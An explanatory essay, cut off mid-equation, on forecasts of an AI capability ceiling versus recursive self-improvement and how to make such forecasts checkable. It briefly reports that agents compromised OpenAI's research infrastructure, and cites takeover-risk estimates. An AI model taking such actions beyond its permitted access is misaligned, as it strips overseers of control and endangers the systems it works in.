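# Forecasts of an AI Capability Ceiling or Recursive Self-Improvement, and How to Test Them

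## What the forecasts are about

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. A capability ceiling is a level of ability beyond which further effort brings little useful gain. Forecasters now attach dates to both. Some expect AI to stop gaining useful ability within a few years. Others expect AI to take over its own development and improve ever faster, which is called an intelligence explosion. A third group expects fast progress with neither a ceiling nor an explosion. Much of the disagreement stems from different views about how AI research works and which of its inputs will run short.

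### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text and other data, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Then they give it tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics came from a form of this later training in which a program can check each answer.

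The quality of a model depends on training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), data and algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute, so a lab has to divide its chips between testing ideas and training the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Most individual gains are small. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, describes the work as a grind through tweaks to architecture, datasets and tooling. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these tweaks together let a lab get about four times as much out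 of the same compute each year.

AI already does a good part of this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments well once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But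 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Humans still mostly choose what to work on. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of it. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by asking its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests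 the models are better suited to giving a useful second opinion than to replacing the researcher.

### From Good's machine to the labs' loop

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after they appeared, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1959. People still cite the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, and so on.

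Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to work out how such a loop would affect the pace of progress. In a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he used the example of a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total returns grow in a straight line: $10, $20, $30. If you reinvest it, they compound. In symbols, y = m·t becomes dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential e^(m·t). He argued that past progress came from human brains that stayed roughly constant, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the source of further progress. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to accelerate explosively, and thought anything in between was unlikely.

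Hanson had begun the exchange some weeks earlier with a historical case that supports the opposite view. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The same objection now applies to a single lab with a very good model, although Engelbart could not copy his engineers and a lab can run many thousands of copies of its model.

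Growth is explosive when its rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger. Compound interest alone is not explosive, because its doubling time stays constant. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives hyperbolic growth as the standard example, which mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. In real systems, friction slows growth into an S-curve long before that date, and nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research.

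### What "recursive self-improvement" now means

Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in 2008 to mean an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, also meant software that improves itself. The labs use the phrase for something more like an organisation, in which models work beside human staff on the next model. The usage has become loose. After OpenAI published two pieces on the subject on one day in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that RSI seemed to be the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the older label for human-level AI) and noted that one of the pieces never spelled out the abbreviation.

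In its weakest sense, "recursive self-improvement" covers AI that writes code for AI developers, while people choose the goal, review the work and decide what to merge. This is already routine.

A stronger claim is that AI carries out research while humans direct it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its target of building an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as setting its own questions and running experiments with less human input, though OpenAI still intends people to supervise. Weston and Foerster (2025), two Meta researchers, want to keep humans involved in research deliberately. They argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*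 that AI built to do research jointly with people is both safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human in the loop. Anthropic uses the term only for this case, and says it has not arrived and is not inevitable. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

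Evidence for the weak claim is only slight evidence for the strong one. A lab whose models write all its code could still depend on a few dozen people to decide which experiments deserve compute. Salvaggio makes a related point by asking what the "self" is, since every loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and something else must supply it when people stop. It is therefore useful to know who each RSI forecaster expects will still pick the experiments and judge the results.

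### Three expectations for the next few years

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the possibilities by using k, a number from nuclear physics, as a metaphor for the return on thinking that goes into better thinking. He said he was not arguing from the analogy. In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. With the same k but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

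Today's forecasts of a ceiling descend from the "fizzle", the case where k is below 1. For example, w units of effort might yield only log(w) units of improvement. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (in natural logarithms). Feeding that improvement back in raises the total to 6.915, where it stays however often the step is repeated. People who forecast a ceiling today think that current exponential trends are the early part of S-curves, and Genewein and colleagues allow that the current approach may meet its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. Anthropic lists a stall as one of three possible futures but calls it unlikely, because none of the curves it can measure has started to flatten.

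People who expect fast progress without runaway self-improvement accept that AI will do much of the research, but they doubt that this will change the shape of the progress curve. Ball calls this outcome "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology". He starts from the fourfold yearly efficiency gain and supposes that a lab has ten times as many researchers, all of them automated. If gains rise in proportion to the number of researchers, the yearly gain becomes fortyfold, which he thinks is unlikely. If human researchers were already finding most of what there was to find, it might be eightfold, or only 4.8-fold.

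Anthropic's second future, which it thinks most likely, also belongs here. In it, AI does most of the work, people set directions and judge results, and efficiency keeps compounding. Amdahl's law limits the speedup. This is a rule from computing that the parts of a process you have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, the whole process would be only five times faster. Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

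The third expectation is self-sustaining acceleration. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, has "a strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), with systems that "increasingly drive their own development". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues from this finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the same findings as showing no clear bottleneck in the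 way.

The last two camps agree on much of what is happening inside the labs today, but they disagree on whether each gain in research ability will more than offset the growing difficulty of the next one.

### A ceiling on what?

Forecasters who predict a ceiling often don't specify what will stop improving. One possibility is that a single method reaches its limit. Current frontier models all use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and more compute and data may be unable to give a Transformer good research judgement. In that case, progress would stall until researchers found a new architecture, and then perhaps resume.

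Progress can also hit a ceiling when the method still works but the next step needs more chips, electricity or money than anyone can supply. This kind of ceiling tends to rise as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The boldest claim, that intelligence itself has a limit near the human level, has little theoretical support. The DeepMind paper treats human-level AI as one point on a continuum whose far end is Universal AI, a mathematical ideal of a maximally intelligent agent. It adds that even a system far beyond human ability would not be omnipotent. A forecaster can therefore be right that one method is close to its limit but wrong to conclude that AI as a whole is.

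Benchmark saturation is easy to mistake for any of these. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. They are flat now because they can't go much higher.

### Four quantities that people confuse

*Time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long a skilled human would need, not how long the AI takes. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

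*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. With four times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a lab has twelve times the effective compute.

*Acceleration* is how many times faster overall capability is improving than in a stated earlier period. A lab that improves as much in one year as it used to in two has an acceleration of 2.

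*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. At an uplift of 10, a researcher finishes in one day what would otherwise take ten days. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which time runs ten times faster, and warns against picturing it as ten extra colleagues, because they would get in each other's way.

Uplift to research labour has to be much larger than the acceleration it causes. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through software alone requires finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast, because growth in training compute doesn't speed up. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find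 as the easy ones are used up, which raises her estimate to roughly 10 times. The equal weighting is an assumption, and a different weighting would change the estimate a lot.

Lines of code do not measure any of the four. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate a more than twofold researcher uplift from coding agents alone (Kwa 2026), but the estimate relies on modelling assumptions that some of his colleagues reject.

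### Where capability stands in December 2026

AI systems now complete large technical projects and produce new mathematics. During 2026 they constructed a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. They moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Their time horizons have grown beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the upper end of the measurable range, and labs have released stronger models since. But long tasks inside a lab still need people. OpenAI reported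 in September that, over the previous half-year, a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully.

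## Turning a prediction into a claim that can be checked

You can check a prediction about AI only if people who disagree about it today would agree later on whether it came true. The prediction therefore needs a milestone, a date, a probability, the conditions under which it applies, and an observation that would count for or against it. Most published predictions lack at least one of these.

Jack Clark's forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026) is more specific than most. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at over 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He argues that AI can already do much and perhaps all of the engineering, and that the field advances mostly through engineering, as people scale a system up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. His figure for 2027 is lower because he thinks research also needs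 some unorthodox ideas, which AI had not produced in a major way when he wrote in May 2026.

The essay describes its milestone in two ways. Near the start, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end, it is a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Building a successor might include inventing new algorithms, but a model might train one just by running a known recipe. The standard of evidence also differs, since an informed guess could establish that a system "could plausibly" do something, while "is able to" requires a demonstration.

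### How the parts go missing

People use the word "timelines" for forecasts of very different events, so two people with "three-year timelines" may agree on very little. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six such events, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point at which humans are out of the loop in AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

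OpenAI set a date for building an automated AI researcher before defining the term. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company intends people to supervise this researcher, so it could meet the goal with humans still in the loop. The date is also a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman added that "we may totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

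Sceptics often make predictions without dates. *A Bear Case* predicts that no known method will lead to human-level AI, but includes the admission "I don't know the timings". Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate is a measurable claim about the present, but it doesn't include a forecast of when the loop might become strong enough.

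Forecasters can also keep moving the date. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman ability at anything digital by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, treats this as the old prediction with a later date in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). Both predictions can be checked, provided someone keeps a record of the earlier one.

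Forecasters often express probabilities in words. Anthropic used "we expect" when it told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compared this with other statements from the company and its chief executive. Some sounded like more than 50%, while phrases such as "pretty well on track" sounded more like 25%. Marcus (2025) listed his prediction of no artificial general intelligence that year under "High confidence". That label could mean 90% or 99%, and a wrong forecast counts much more against someone who said 99%.

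Headlines tend to drop a forecast's conditions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year "if we do not slow". He meant AI so much better than humans at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. The headline of Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", omits both the probability and the condition.

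Clark is unusual in stating what a miss would mean. If automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach. His 60% forecast doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it leaves up to a 40% chance of a miss. If you give equal credence to Clark's 60% and a sceptic's 10%, a miss should lower your credence in Clark's view from 50% to 31%, because it had a 40% chance on his view and a 90% chance on the sceptic's. A success should raise your credence in his view to 86%, so it would be much more informative than a miss.

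### The forecasts on record

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was among them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

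Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's recent success in mathematics. In that field, AI is strongest at well-scoped problems where persistence and knowledge of many fields help, and he thinks AI research consists mostly of such problems.

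*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) comes closest to offering two opposed forecasts of one event. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about the likelihood of a software-only singularity, in which better AIs use a fixed pool of compute so much more efficiently that they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it 10–20% over the next three years and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. However, Patel's written summary lists Erdil's forecast as around 20% for "before 2029", which is only about two years away.

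Dated predictions of a plateau are vaguer. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 people will broadly acknowledge that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are plateauing. Lunt thinks their architecture suits recall and step-by-step processing but not the unconscious search that produces new ideas. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus could win even if AI kept improving quickly, so the bet tests whether AI falls short of that threshold, not whether it has reached a ceiling.

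| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | By when | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | Frontier model able to train its successor alone | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; over 60% | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
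| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | Under 50%, but "not so far under" | None stated |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Nov 2027 | About 1/3 | Development does not slow |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel | Nov 2026 | Software-only singularity | About Nov 2029 | Over 50% | No substantial slowdown |
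| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Nov 2026 | Software-only singularity | About Nov 2029 | 10–20% | None stated |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50% (median) | None stated |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025, repeated Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None: a goal | Safety permitting |
| Anthropic, quoted by Redwood Research | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | "We expect" | None stated |
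| Redwood Research | Late 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | About 6% | None stated |
| Musk, quoted by Marcus | Aug 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | None stated | None stated |
| Lunt | 2025 | LLMs "broadly acknowledged to be plateauing" | End of 2027 | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus, in Marcus and Brundage | Dec 2024 | AI can do fewer than 8 of 10 set tasks | End of 2027 | None stated | Modest cost per task |

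Betting odds can substitute for a missing probability, but only for the person who offered them. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worth offering only if he is at least 91% sure he will win. Marcus has reason to accept if he thinks Brundage's chance of winning is anywhere below 91%, so his acceptance tells us almost nothing about what he believes.

### The most likely year and the median year

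In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely for an intelligence explosion, though many readers took it for the date by which the team thought one more likely than not. His median, the date by which he gave even odds, had moved to 2028 during the writing, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance that things move at least that quickly.

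In these forecasts, the mode (the most likely year) usually comes before the median, because the possible dates start today but extend decades into the future. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave an intelligence explosion a 12% chance of happening in 2026, 22% in 2027 and 18% in 2028, and spread the other 48% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it happens by the end of 2027 is only 34%. The running total doesn't pass 50% until 2028, which is the median. If no intelligence explosion has happened by the end of 2027, that is the outcome the forecaster considered about twice as likely as the alternative.

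The project's November 2026 forecast makes a stronger claim than the scenario did. If SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, then 2027 is also the median year, and a miss would count more heavily against the forecast.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Christiano and the AI Futures Project forecast what will happen if developers don't slow down. To turn a conditional forecast like this into an unconditional one, you also need the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone if a slowdown happens.

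P(milestone) = P(milestone | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(milestone | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

If there is a 40% chance of a substantial slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year from Christiano's one-third to 5%, the overall chance is 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 22%. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover also depends on the pace of development. He puts the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and says it would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed.

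The condition that labs don't slow down may well fail. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes and expects that labs will routinely choose to slow down until they have common safety standards. If they do, a forecast that depends on this condition is void rather than wrong.

Making a forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown also gives the forecaster an excuse, because almost any delay can look like a slowdown after a miss. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips running one type of training on its Astra models by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop, so the amount of computing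 hardly fell. The condition therefore needs a threshold. For example, the forecast could be void if two or more leading developers deliberately stop training frontier models for at least three months.

### How an outsider could tell

The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. No company ever has to make that choice, so an outsider has to infer the preference. If a lab finishes less software in a week when its coding agents are down than in a week when its engineers are on holiday and the agents keep running, that points towards AC. A week may be too short to tell, though, because unmaintained code may not cause problems until months later. A lab that has reached AC might also still be hiring engineers, since they can still be useful.

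SAR is harder to observe because it compares automated researchers alone with excellent humans who have no AI, while any real lab has humans with AI, who might outperform both. The direct test would be to give an automated team and a human team without AI equal compute for several months, then compare the models they produce, but no lab is likely to take AI away from its best researchers for that long. Outsiders will probably have to rely on internal records, or on evaluators with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

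TED-AI would be the easiest of these to recognise once a company released it, because people in every profession could try it on their own work. Employment figures would be a poor test because, as Redwood Research points out about Anthropic's similar milestone, AI could be capable of nearly all remote office work even if there weren't enough compute to do it all at once. People could also argue about every exception to "virtually all tasks", and a lab might keep such a system private for months.

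A model that builds its successor should leave evidence in training logs and records of who decided what. But Clark's milestone may be too easy to meet. He expects someone to demonstrate it with a smaller, non-frontier model within a year or two, and his wording doesn't require the successor to be better than the model that built it, or to be finished as fast as a human team could have built it. He thinks even fairly uncreative AI could push itself forward, only more slowly. His milestone could therefore be met without any acceleration, whereas SAR includes a comparison with the best human researchers.

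The bet between Marcus and Brundage shows how much work a fair test takes. They agreed that judges would decide, that the tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, and that each task should use no more than about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort. They had to revise the task of turning "arbitrary" mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. It became a test on 20 papers, with success required on all 20 and limits on what background the proofs could assume. The judges will still have to decide what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book.

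### Rewriting a ceiling claim

Lunt's prediction that people will broadly acknowledge a plateau is about opinion, which can shift even if the technology doesn't change. The first step is therefore to replace the acknowledgement with a measurement. A single benchmark may saturate, so a better choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI makes by statistically combining many benchmarks into one ability scale.

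Next, decide how flat a plateau is. Progress at half the earlier pace would be a slowdown, but it would still bring useful gains. A quarter of the earlier pace is a reasonable line, and the two sides could bargain over it. Then rule out the wrong causes. A ceiling means that further effort brings little gain, so effort has to continue. The question becomes:

*If leading developers together use at least as much training compute in 2027 as in 2026, and there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, will the highest ECI score of any publicly released model rise less than a quarter as much during 2027 as it did during 2026?*

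Epoch's published scores on 31 March 2028 would settle the question. It is void if Epoch stops publishing the index or if most of the component benchmarks have saturated. The answer could be "no", against the ceiling claim, as soon as the highest score so far has risen by a quarter of the 2026 gain, because that score can never fall. This version covers every kind of AI, so it is a bolder claim than Lunt's, which is about LLMs. If a new architecture caused the rise, Lunt could still be right about LLMs, so the forecaster should say beforehand whether such a rise counts.

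Lunt would still have to supply a probability and drop the escape clauses. For example, another prediction on the list is that AI won't generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The Navier–Stokes result counts against this on any ordinary reading, but a determined defender could call each new discovery an accident.

### Rewriting a self-improvement claim

Clark's essay opens with the prediction that "AI systems are about to start building themselves", which needs to be more specific before anyone can check it. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by translating the phrase into abilities. The clearest was automating AI research at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and chose the start of July 2027 as the date to declare the prediction failed if AI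 still lacked these abilities.

For Clark's sentence, "themselves" has to mean a better model, or a retrained copy would count. "Building" has to be an event, since outsiders can't see an ability that nobody uses. And "no human involvement" needs a list, because people will still pay for the chips and may stop a run for safety reasons. With a date, the question is:

*By 31 December 2028, will a leading developer have produced a model that beats its previous best on the ECI, in no more time than the previous one took, without any person choosing an experiment, writing or correcting code, or judging a result along the way?*

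The claim resolves "yes" if the developer says so publicly and an outside evaluator with access to the logs confirms it by 30 June 2029. The extra six months are there in case a lab keeps its best model private. The exemption for a deliberate slowdown applies here too.

This question is stricter than Clark's, so his 60% doesn't carry over. If there is a 70% chance that a lab with the ability would use it this way, and an 80% chance that outsiders would then get confirmation, the figure drops to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. The 70% and 80% are guesses, but leaving them out would be the same as setting both to 100%.

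A two-year forecast can be checked early by working out what should happen first. Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's forecast by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length and working backwards from March 2027. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would fully automate their work by December. For Clark's claim, a useful early sign is the share of AI research that AI leads. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that share were still below half at the end of 2027, full automation a year later would look much less likely.

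A "yes" to the question above would still not establish an intelligence explosion. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) observes that claims about imminent self-improvement combine a view about direction with a view about speed. The question mostly tests direction. Testing speed requires another question, such as whether the ECI rises at least twice as much in the year after the first such model as in the year before it.

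## Testing the claim that a ceiling is near

Every method has some limit, so anyone who forecasts a plateau by the end of 2027 needs a reason to think the limit is close. Some forecasters point to the nature of intelligence, some to the way language models learn, and others to the supply of data, chips, power and money. These arguments lead to different predictions, so a result that refutes one may not count against the others.

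### A ball that can only get rounder

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. He has since called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, more work changes little.

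This builds on the sound idea that every learner needs some evidence to rule out wrong guesses. If a game has 16 equally likely rules and each move answers one yes-or-no question, even a perfect player needs four moves to be sure of the rule. A player who takes five can improve by only one move. Chollet thinks humans already learn from close to the minimum evidence needed, and that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

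If he is right, AI should catch up with people at learning new tasks over the next year or two and then barely surpass them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, is a first measure of this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So the typical player was well short of the bound. But the players were ordinary members of the public, and the best humans may be much closer to it. Each level also requires a minimum number of actions, so later models can't keep halving the number they use.

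Towell replies that external tools don't remove the main human limit. You can write 500 variables in a notebook but still can't consider how they all interact at once. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, succeeded at such a problem after people with supercomputers had failed for decades. Towell also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no algorithm is best on all possible problems. The theorem is weaker support, because it averages over problems with no pattern, and real problems usually have one.

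For a forecaster, the more important reply is that AI systems doing research can be copied. Even if each copy learned from an experiment only as efficiently as a person does, a lab could run thousands of them day and night. Chollet's bound could therefore hold and still allow large gains in useful ability.

### Chiang's missing examples

*Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, questioned Good's inference that a machine smarter than people could build one smarter still. Using IQ for the sake of argument, Chiang reasoned that if a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone to 350, then people with IQs of 130 or 160 should be able to do the easier job of raising someone from 70 to 100, but none of them has done so.

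Chiang compared Good's reasoning to Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from a definition of God, and argued that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives us no reason to believe we can build one. In a passage quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he also asked how far anyone can optimise a system for every situation at once. He did not claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He expected innovation to keep speeding up, but he attributed this to billions of people having better tools.

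His argument therefore implies a continued need for human researchers more than a plateau in capability. If he is right, over the next two years labs should gain from AI tools but stall wherever they remove human researchers from the work.

The best reply is that an AI model is much easier to modify than a brain. Engineers can edit a model, copy the result a thousand times and keep the best copy, which nobody can do with a person's neurons. Chiang found no examples at the low end among humans, but some now exist among machines. Claude has sped up a small model's training about 52-fold. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it on the attempts that reached the right answer. People still chose the goals in both cases, so these examples do not yet refute Chiang's view that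 progress needs people.

### Training on one's own output

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) presents the most mathematical case for a ceiling. If developers train each new model only to imitate the previous model's output, the new model can at best be an exact copy, so imitation alone gives no improvement.

In practice the copy also gets worse, because each generation learns from a finite sample and rare outputs drop out by chance. If diversity is the probability that two random outputs differ, then in Zenil's simplest model each generation multiplies the expected diversity by (1 − 1/N), where N is the number of samples. After 100 generations, about 37% of the diversity remains if N is 100, and 99.99% if N is a million.

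Outside data can correct the drift. If P is the real distribution, Q<sub>t</sub> is the model's distribution in generation t, and α<sub>t</sub> is the share of outside data, then

Q<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>P + (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)Q<sub>t</sub>

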